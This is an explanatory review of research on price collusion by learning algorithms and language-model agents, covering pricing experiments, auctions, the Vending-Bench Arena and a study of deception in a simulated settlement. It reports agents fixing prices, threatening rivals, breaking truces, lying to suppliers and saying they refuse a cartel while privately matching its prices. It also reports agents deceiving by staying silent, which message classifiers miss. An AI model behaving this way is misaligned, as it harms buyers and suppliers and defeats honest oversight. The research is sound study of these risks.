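The 0.95 is the discount factor, which makes a price's value depend partly on the profits it leads to later. The program often tries prices at random at first, and over time it increasingly picks the one with the highest value.

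Q-learning programs take a very long time to train. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of them for 2 million periods each. With one price change a minute, that would take almost four years, while the 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' language-model experiment would take five hours. A language model has already been trained on text about price wars before it sets its first price, and it can start in a new market without further training. A company could therefore use one where a Q-learning program would be impractical.

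Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and then both climbed back to their earlier prices. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the programs climb back by repeatedly matching each other's price, each time at a slightly higher level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern, with prices about two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, so punishment seems to deter that form of cheating, but other forms can still be profitable. The researchers froze a program's strategy and calculated the most profitable way to play against it. Playing that way raised profits by 17.5% on average.

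Two further tests suggest that the programs are not deliberately punishing each other. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price *increase*, even though the increase did not threaten it. And when the researchers paired programs from different training runs without letting them learn further, prices fell to only 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. They conclude that these high prices last because the programs never try the deviation that would be profitable.

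*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes GRIM from what it calls naive collusion. GRIM is an equilibrium between patient sellers, while naive collusion is one only if the price is already the one-round Nash price. Q-learning programs can end up in either.

### Collusion or poor pricing?

Language models could also be charging high prices by mistake, for example because an agent misjudges demand, copies its rival or stops experimenting too early. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work warns against treating high prices set by algorithms as collusion.

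Fish and colleagues first tested whether five models could set prices well in a market with no competitor. Only GPT-4 found the best price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Its high prices against a rival are therefore hard to attribute to general incompetence at pricing. But customers in that test always responded to a given price in the same way, whereas a rival changes its own price, so a model could pass the test and still misjudge a competitor.

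*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of poor pricing. It tested four models, each its company's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers used the same model in a market like Fish and colleagues', with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each model had 20 runs of 200 periods. In the profit column, 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

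| Model | Average price | Profit | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs priced far above monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 nano charged the most and earned less than it would have by competing. Its plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. This imitation hurts both buyers and sellers. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, and in four runs they stayed there, earning less than half the Nash profit. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, which is a reason to be cautious about agents' written explanations in general.

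Claude's markets and most of Gemini's look much more like successful collusion. But across all the markets containing these models, including those that mixed different models, they rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude 18% of the time. In the first 30 periods, both did so about half the time. An agent might still hold its price because it remembers those early cuts, but a rival that undercut one of these models later would usually not face a price cut in the next period.

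Telling agents to care less about the future could in principle distinguish the explanations, because it should lower prices if agents keep them high for fear of future losses. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting text to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before. They present this as a sign that high prices are robust, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism because the text gave no discount rate. Even a seller that valued the next period's profit at half of this period's would have a discount factor of 0.5, above the GRIM threshold of about 0.39 in that market.

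Bichler and colleagues varied what the agents could see. In the logit market, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise above the Nash price, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Shortening the history left prices high, unlike in the social dilemmas described earlier, where history length often had a large effect. Agents with full histories and visible rival prices wrote about their rivals in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% for agents with summaries and no rival prices. Reactions to the rival therefore seem to contribute to the high prices. But an agent that can't see its rival's price can neither copy it nor punish a cut, so the experiment doesn't separate imitation from punishment. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the high prices are an equilibrium, and note that a seller might still gain by undercutting.

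Tran and Yu tested directly whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Both used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cut, apart from some noise in the models' output.

They also multiplied all prices and costs by 10. This changes only the currency unit, so a real equilibrium, collusive or not, should stay at the same point between the Nash and monopoly prices. But Qwen3-8B's prices went from 186% of the way from Nash to monopoly in the original currency to 98% in the new one. It also hardly reacted when a rival cut its price, so its high prices seem to come from a tendency to choose certain numbers. With Fish and colleagues' prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's prices also shifted with the currency, from 13% to 24%, and it lowered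 its price by only 23 cents for each dollar a rival cut. Garra, however, found no significant effect of the currency unit on DeepSeek.

Of the nine prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished its rival for cutting its price. With Fish and colleagues' prompts, it cut its own price by about $1.01 for each dollar its rival cut, far more than it needed to maximise its current profit. This is the best evidence that a language model in this market does more than drift or copy its own past prices. An agent that always matched its rival's price would do the same, but Tran and Yu count any response that makes undercutting unprofitable as enforcement, whatever the agent's reason.

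The test could not show whether undercutting would have been profitable, even for GPT-5.2. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions looked like a cartel. On average, its prices were above the monopoly level, but its profits were only 27% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, so it also priced badly in some sessions.

The cause of high prices affects how long they can last. If nobody punishes a price cut, a seller with a better agent can take its rivals' customers, which is one reason markets with different models may behave differently. In Lee's four Gemini markets where prices stopped changing at 3.00, a seller that cut its price to 1.75 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. If its rivals had then matched the cut in full, as GPT-5.2 did, that gain would have lasted only one period. But because 1.75 is much closer to the monopoly price, all four sellers would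 still have earned more than at 3.00, and buyers would have paid less.

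## What happens to prices when the competing agents differ

Most pricing experiments so far have given every seller the same model, instructions and data. Real competitors buy software from different vendors, see different parts of the market and differ in how long they can wait for a profit. Some of these differences make tacit collusion harder in theory, and in experiments they often lower prices, though seldom to the competitive level.

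### Why differences should weaken collusion

A high price lasts only if every seller prefers it to undercutting, so the least patient seller sets the limit. Take the earlier example in which each seller sells 10 − 2p + q units and the competitive price is $4. If a seller who cheats drops to $4 and its rival follows GRIM, sustaining a shared price P requires each seller to have a discount factor of at least

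d = (P − 4)/3.

This gives a threshold of 0.5 at $5.50, as before, and 0.2 at $4.60. A seller with a discount factor of 0.2 would therefore undercut at $5.50, however patient its rival, but the two could still sustain $4.60. A seller that cares only about the current round has a discount factor of 0 and undercuts any price above $4.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend this reasoning to sellers with incomplete data. If the rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

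d = gain ÷ (gain + ρ × loss),

where the gain is the extra profit in the round of cheating and the loss is the profit given up in each later round of punishment. At $5.50 both are $2.25. The threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time, and 1, which no seller reaches, if it never does. Since what matters is the rival's chance of noticing, the seller with the better data has more reason to cheat.

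### Differences in patience and data

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used the two-seller market from Fish and colleagues' experiment, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. The prompt stated each agent's discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or at period 1,000.

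The researchers first tested the model on problems with known answers. When the prompt gave the demand formula for a single round, one agent came within 5% of the equilibrium price in 46 of 50 trials and the other in 42. An agent alone in a market, without the formula, settled within 1% of the best price by period 224. Two impatient agents settled at the competitive price. These results make it less likely that the patient agents charged high prices simply because they were bad at pricing.

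| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Periods until the run settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One with rival's prices, one without | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One large model, one small | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| One patient, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
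| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in period 1,000, so those rows understate the average.

Unequal patience and unequal data each cut the price rise by more than half. In theory, the reduction should be complete, because an impatient seller should undercut any price above $1.47. Price leadership could explain most of the remaining rise without any threat of punishment. If one seller holds its price and the other always makes the most profitable immediate reply, the first does best in this market by holding about $1.64, and the second replies with about $1.54. The first seller then earns slightly more than in the one-round equilibrium even though its rival undercuts it, and the average price is about 8% above the competitive level. In the run that Keppo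 and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent held about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60.

The unequal-data run they describe looks similar. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, citing the missing data. The better-informed agent first tried raising its price, saw no response, and settled at $1.55. This matches the prediction that the seller with better data will cheat. But the other agent could have detected a price cut from its own sales. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one drops to $1.60, the other loses a third of its sales. Its failure to react may therefore be due as much to how it used the data it had as to the data it lacked.

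### More sellers and other algorithms

Keppo and colleagues understate the price rises for three, four and five sellers because they measure them against the two-seller equilibrium. The equilibrium price falls with more sellers, to about $1.37, $1.33 and $1.31, so the rises are 46%, 23% and 15% instead of 36%, 11% and 3%. Three agents charged $2.00, the price that maximises their joint profit, but they may have chosen it only because it is a round number. Four agents priced about 42% of the way from the equilibrium to the joint-profit price, and five priced about 26% of the way. Adding sellers beyond three lowered prices, but five agents still charged more than the equilibrium price after 1,000 periods.

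A Q-learning program prevented prices from settling when it competed with a language-model agent, whether or not it kept learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the program could not interpret the agent's attempts to cooperate. But the program had trained against another Q-learning program, and such programs also do badly with Q-learning partners from a different training run. The partner's unfamiliarity may therefore matter more than the difference in algorithm.

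Bichler and colleagues found similar prices in the same market with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. The agent's price averaged about 6% above the competitive level against three standard learning programs (two runs each), and slightly above the monopoly price against a copy of itself.

### GPT-5-mini and an instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. They then added an instruction to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how.

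| Sellers | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| Two impatient | $1.05 | $1.03 |
| One patient, one impatient | $2.00 | $1.05 |
| One with rival's prices, one without | $2.09 | $1.44 |

Under the original prompt, both mixed pairs charged less than two patient agents, which Keppo and colleagues take as support for their main finding. But the patient pair's price of $2.31 is far above the monopoly price. When both sellers charge $2.31, their profit is only about 14% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with about 96% when both charge $2.00. Mixing patient and impatient agents therefore lowered the price but probably raised the pair's profit.

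The impatient pair, by contrast, priced too low, at $1.05 against a cost of $1. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of its equilibrium profit, so these agents were not maximising current profit either. GPT-5-mini therefore failed the check that the DeepSeek-based model had passed, and its results are weaker evidence about collusion.

The instruction brought prices close to cost in three conditions and close to the competitive level in the fourth. Agents that obeyed it usually gave up nearly all their profit, which few real sellers would accept. In the quantity-setting market that *Institutional AI* borrowed from Lin and colleagues, however, a written ban on collusion produced no reliable improvement. Garra found that warning DeepSeek agents about monitoring reduced the difference between the two instruction texts but did not reliably bring prices down to the competitive level.

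### Mixing models from four companies

The sellers in these tests mostly shared a model. Lee instead gave four sellers the same goal and data but varied which company's model each one used. Lee tested eleven market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers using each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition was run 20 times for 200 periods. In the same-model markets described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually kept prices high and profitable, while DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano usually did not.

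In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The "expected" columns show the average result of the same-model markets for the models involved.

| Market | Price | Expected price | Profit | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 35% | 29% |
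| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 2% | 40% |

Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 31% and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.38). Lee argues that the effect of mixing depends on which models are in the market, and that Gemini makes markets more collusive. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 periods and mostly stopped, so markets that started with higher prices tended to keep them.

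The evidence that a Gemini seller raises profits is uneven. Gemini clearly raised profits in two pairings, but in its pairing with GPT the average profit was 5% in one batch of ten runs and 65% in the other. Profits were close to competitive in the market with all four models, which included a Gemini seller. In Lee's main test, none of the seven differences in profit remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

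Prices changed more consistently than profits. In all seven mixed markets the average price was below the expected price, though only slightly for Gemini and Claude. Gemini and DeepSeek together earned more at a lower price partly because sellers in Gemini-only markets sometimes stayed at 3.00, where over 90% of customers buy nothing. Prices fell most in markets with GPT-5 nano, whose sellers had overcharged when competing only with each other. A mixed market can therefore be better for sellers than the average of its same-model markets without being worse for buyers.

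GPT-5 nano also kept markets from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. An unpredictable seller can push prices down. Garra added a third seller that drew random prices from around the old two-seller equilibrium, and the two DeepSeek agents' prices fell below the new three-seller equilibrium, even though the added seller wasn't deliberately undercutting them. In Lee's experiment, however, Gemini and GPT sellers together still charged 2.06 on average. Unpredictability alone evidently doesn't ensure low prices, and the level around which the unpredictable seller's prices vary probably matters.

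### Who profits from a high price

A seller that keeps its price high helps any rival that charges a little less. In Lee's market, four sellers at the monopoly price of 2.05 earn 0.20 each per period. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the others don't react, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

Even a much smaller price difference can earn the lower-priced seller more profit. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, a Gemini seller earns about 0.167 and a DeepSeek seller about 0.197, or 18% more. The difference lasted because Gemini rarely responded to late undercuts. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, except that Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

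Economists call this pattern price leadership. One seller sets a high price, and others sell more by staying just below it. The leader can still benefit. Gemini sellers earned less than their DeepSeek rivals, but far more than they would have if everyone had competed.

Keppo and colleagues describe a similar relationship between their 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version. In one run, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 periods, while the smaller one changed its price 83 times. The larger model also mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times, and the smaller one gradually began to follow its prices, so Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader. It may have led the way to a stable price, but once the smaller model had settled between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one undercut it by moving to $1.75. At $1.75 against $1.80, the larger model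 would earn about 15% more than the smaller one. Because no test paired two small models, it's unclear whether prices settled slowly because the models differed in size or because one of them was small.

Bichler and colleagues produced the same pattern with a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, by giving the two agents different information and having them answer in different ways. One agent saw the full price history and named a price. The other saw a summary and gave probabilities for 21 possible prices, from which the program drew one. In their market, the cheaper seller takes every customer, the cost is 0.10 and no customer pays more than 0.36.

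When both agents could see the rival's price, the full-history agent ended up charging 0.36. The summary agent matched that price in two thirds of the last 100 periods, charged one step less in the rest, and took 66% of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its rival's price, prices moved in cycles. The full-history agent held a high price, lost its customers, cut its price briefly to win them back, and then returned to the high price. The market price averaged 0.26, and the summary agent took 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this anchor-and-harvest. They ran each version only once, and in other pairings the full-history agent profited from undercutting instead.

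### Why the studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing different agents has no consistent effect on profits. These two studies and the one by Bichler and colleagues differ in design in several ways.

| | Keppo and colleagues | Lee | Bichler and colleagues, mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One reasoning model in most tests | Four companies' cheapest models, little or no reasoning | Mostly Gemini 3 Flash |
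| Sellers in mixed markets | 2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Length in periods | Up to 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Past periods in the prompt | 100 | 20 | 100, full or summarised |
| Rivals' prices | Hidden from one seller in the data test | Visible | Visible or hidden |
| Runs per mixed market | 10 | 20 | 1 |

Prices fell most consistently when researchers changed the sellers' incentives, and theory gives a clear prediction only for those changes. Making a seller impatient, or hiding its rival's price, changes the incentive to undercut. Replacing a seller's model with another company's changes habits, such as the opening price, but not the incentives. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found that two firms with models from different companies divided markets about as much as two with the same model.

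The length of the runs probably explains little. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within 30 periods, and a pilot with 300 periods gave nearly the same results, although Keppo and colleagues' four-seller markets needed 542 periods to settle. The number of sellers may matter more, because one Gemini seller among four has less influence on the price than one of two. In Bichler and colleagues' single runs, prices ended near cost in all three markets where the three sellers included both full-history and summary agents, but stayed at the maximum in the market with four full-history agents.

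The effects of unequal information are harder to compare across studies. When one seller could not see its rival's price, prices rose much less in Keppo and colleagues' ten runs but stayed well above cost in Bichler and colleagues' single run. The better-informed agent stopped trying to raise prices and instead undercut its rival in Keppo and colleagues' runs, but kept returning to a high price in Bichler and colleagues' run. Prices in a mixed market therefore seem to depend on whether some seller keeps restoring the high price and whether the others stay just below it.

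An agent can reach high prices even with a very different algorithm. Bichler and colleagues paired their full-history agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after every period with a sale and lowered it one step after every period without one. The agent began to match the rule's price, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. By period 21 both had reached the maximum price, and they stayed there. When the agent instead faced a faster-learning program that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, the program priced one or two steps below the agent's high price. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. The program took 71% of the profit over the full 300 periods.

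## Agreements, lies and broken promises between agents that can talk

In the pricing experiments described above, a seller could suggest a higher price only by charging it and waiting to see whether its rivals followed. Agents that exchange messages can name a price, propose who should sell which products, threaten a price war, or lie about their plans. They still can't enforce a promise, so an agent that breaks one risks only retaliation from its rivals.

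### When a price agreement can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product, buyers all go to the cheapest, and sellers with equal prices share the sales equally. If they agree on a price that earns them 1 per round in total, each gets 1/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets almost 1 in that round, then nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. With a discount factor of d, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − d), which is at least as good as cheating if

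d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. If the other sellers take k rounds to respond, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so a delay of seven rounds raises the threshold for three sellers to 0.94.

Messages don't change these thresholds. They help sellers settle on one of the many high prices they are patient enough to sustain, without costly trial and error, and they let a seller announce the punishment before anyone cheats.

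In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid the same wholesale price of 10. It wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. Anthropic's description gives no price levels, so it is unclear how much more buyers paid than in the version without messages.

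Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation, so a proposal from one agent is likely to suit the others. But similarity can also ruin an agreement. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude.

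### An auction with an optional chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 simulation in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds. Buyers and sellers submitted sealed offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. A seller who asked $70 and was matched with a buyer bidding $93 would receive $81.50. A seller could therefore raise the price by asking more, but might lose the buyer to a cheaper seller unless the sellers formed a cartel.

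The prompt told each agent to maximise its total profit and explained how to send messages, without suggesting a use for them. An agent could stay silent by sending an empty message. Sellers running models from every major developer proposed minimum asks in the chat, and some took turns winning. In one game, an o4-mini seller said it would ask 79, requested that the others ask at least 80 so that it would get the match, and offered to rotate in the next round.

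OpenAI's o3 read the game logs and scored the agents' anticompetitive conduct out of 10. For some of the 13 models, the table shows the share of games that scored 7 or more.

| Company | Reasoning model | Model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75% | Grok 3 Beta: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62% | GPT-4o: 23% |

Models that reasoned before acting mostly scored higher, perhaps because they were better at finding the profitable plan. Grok 3 Mini was an exception. At its high reasoning setting it scored 30%, lower than two Claude models with reasoning turned off, which scored 32% and 36%.

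These shares measure what agents wrote, not what buyers paid, and the judge counted a broad range of behaviour as collusion. When the experimenters blocked messages between agents in the same role, some sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and the judge scored this 9 out of 10. Such a deal bypasses the sealed auction and may shut out other traders, but buyers and sellers agree on prices in most markets, and the harm differs from that of three sellers fixing a minimum price.

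The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to treat following the rules as someone else's responsibility. The experimenters told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that another system managed risk checks. They did not compare this prompt with one that forbids price coordination, but left that for later work.

### A year of rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year, which gives agents more time to regret an agreement than eight rounds do. It builds on a single-player test described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and an agent that can't pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers overcharge or switch terms after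 a deal, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and agents are scored only on their balance at the end.

In the Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location, and customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. The agents can trade goods and email one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they use pseudonyms. Agents can also complain to management about a rival's unfair behaviour, but in the July 2026 games every email to management got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) compares this to companies whose channels for raising concerns have no effect.

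The formula above gives a rough idea of when cheating should pay. An agent that cares only about its final balance values every day's profit equally. Suppose three agents share the market equally, and one cheats and takes all the profit for a week before a price war wipes out everyone's profit for the rest of the year. A week of the whole market's profit equals three weeks of a one-third share, so cheating pays only in the last three weeks of the year.

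### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In Andon Labs' Arena results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was buying from others too, and got a 40% discount. Radio Royal reports that when the GPT machine ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. This required no lie or agreement, and a shop in a competitive market might do the same.

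Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May, colluded less often, but some of its cartels were well organised. In one game it asked itself whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals who undercut the agreed price. In one email it warned that a rival called Eastport "would bleed out first" in a price war, because Opus and another agent had more money in reserve. Researchers had trouble finding this kind of punishment among pricing agents that could not exchange messages.

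When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning put ethics and integrity ahead of short-term gains. The difference would matter in a market where agents learn that nobody enforces the rules, because avoiding consequences would no longer be a reason to refuse.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a partial return to the earlier conduct in June. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which cartels formed in 9 of Fable 5's 12 games and 4 of Opus 4.8's 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable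 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high.

Fable 5's reasoning was inconsistent even within a single game. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In another case, according to NeuronFeed, it refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Researchers counting agreements would record this as a refusal, though buyers might pay as much as they would under a cartel.

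Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easily someone could detect the act, not how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. The model may simply have seen more training examples in which insurance fraud was clearly wrong.

### Opus 5 and the broken truces

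In July, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol committed the best-known betrayal. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy a drink and go to the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each of the three agents sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60, nearly three times as much, until its rivals respond. On the estimate above, undercutting them early in the year would still be a bad trade if they responded with a lasting price war. Sol may have expected a slow or mild response. TechRepublic also describes the agents' goal as making more money than the other models, and a deal that enriches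 everyone equally is less useful to an agent trying to finish first.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it dropped a deal with Kimi but did not say so for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting Kimi. It also set up as a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later went back to proposing price floors and ways to split up products.

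The count of 11 is hard to interpret because an agent that makes more truces has more to break, and the published figures don't include how many each model made. They also don't distinguish truces broken for profit from those an agent dropped because it thought a rival had already cheated. Still, these promises were clearly much weaker than those in the bug-checking task, where Cahyono's agents often stuck to an agreement after the reward for it had stopped. Those agents had little to gain by breaking it, whereas a vending agent can gain a day's sales by cutting its price by a cent.

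On Andon Labs' leaderboard, $11,182 is Opus 5's average balance in the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray. Several reports, including those by TechRepublic and Vending Times, instead present it as the model's balance in the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with Opus 5's $8.54.

Opus 5 broke the most truces and lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its Arena games and finished last, so betrayal and collusion were not reliable ways to win. The models also differ in how well they negotiate with suppliers and keep their machines stocked, so these results can't show whether either model would have earned more by keeping its word.

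### No cartels, but lies to suppliers

In the September Arena results, by contrast, none of the three new models colluded in any of their four games against one another (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

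All three models lied to suppliers, however. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes memory lapses, which are common in a run of thousands of messages. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly that much. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was currently paying the discounted prices it had requested, and the competitor matched them.

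A model that refuses to fix prices with its rivals may still lie to its suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen do this, and it was also among the most profitable. Training or instructions meant to prevent cartels might not stop other kinds of dishonesty, especially where a lie brings an immediate discount and the supplier can't check it.

Some agents are better than others at noticing lies. Anthropic had Claude models make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The models weren't warned that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A supplier that receives a made-up quote has a harder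 task because it usually has no second report to compare it with.

### Deception among agents with the same goals

A seller has an obvious motive to mislead a rival or a supplier. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, an ICML 2026 paper on "strategic silence", Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that agents also deceive others who want the same thing. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement, where the agents gathered resources and could write to one another freely. The prompts gave each agent a goal in the form of a story and never mentioned deception or strategy. The agents' goals agreed in some groups, conflicted in others, and were mixed in the rest.

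Across 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, 28.65% of messages were deceptive in groups with shared goals, compared with 21.65% in competitive groups and 19.31% in mixed ones.

The researchers classified individual messages as deceptive or not, and rounds as premeditated or impulsive. A round was premeditated if the agent's private plan showed an intent to deceive before the agent said anything in public. Among agents with shared goals, about 19% of rounds were premeditated (4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one), compared with about 80% among competitive agents.

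Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. The agents had planned to withhold something and did so by keeping quiet. A message classifier can catch the lie when an agent finds ten units of food and reports two. If the agent reports nothing, the others are just as badly informed, but there is no message to classify.

Competitive agents sent fewer messages and hoarded more, so the gap in deception is much wider per opportunity to send a message than per message sent. Suppose agents with shared goals send a message at all of 100 opportunities and competitive agents at only 40. At the per-message rates above, the first group sends about 29 deceptive messages and the second about 9. Shi and colleagues report a gap of 2.22 per opportunity and 0.65 per message in Cohen's d, which measures differences in units of the typical spread between observations. But the competitive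 agents often stayed silent deliberately, so their lower rate of false messages does not make them more honest.

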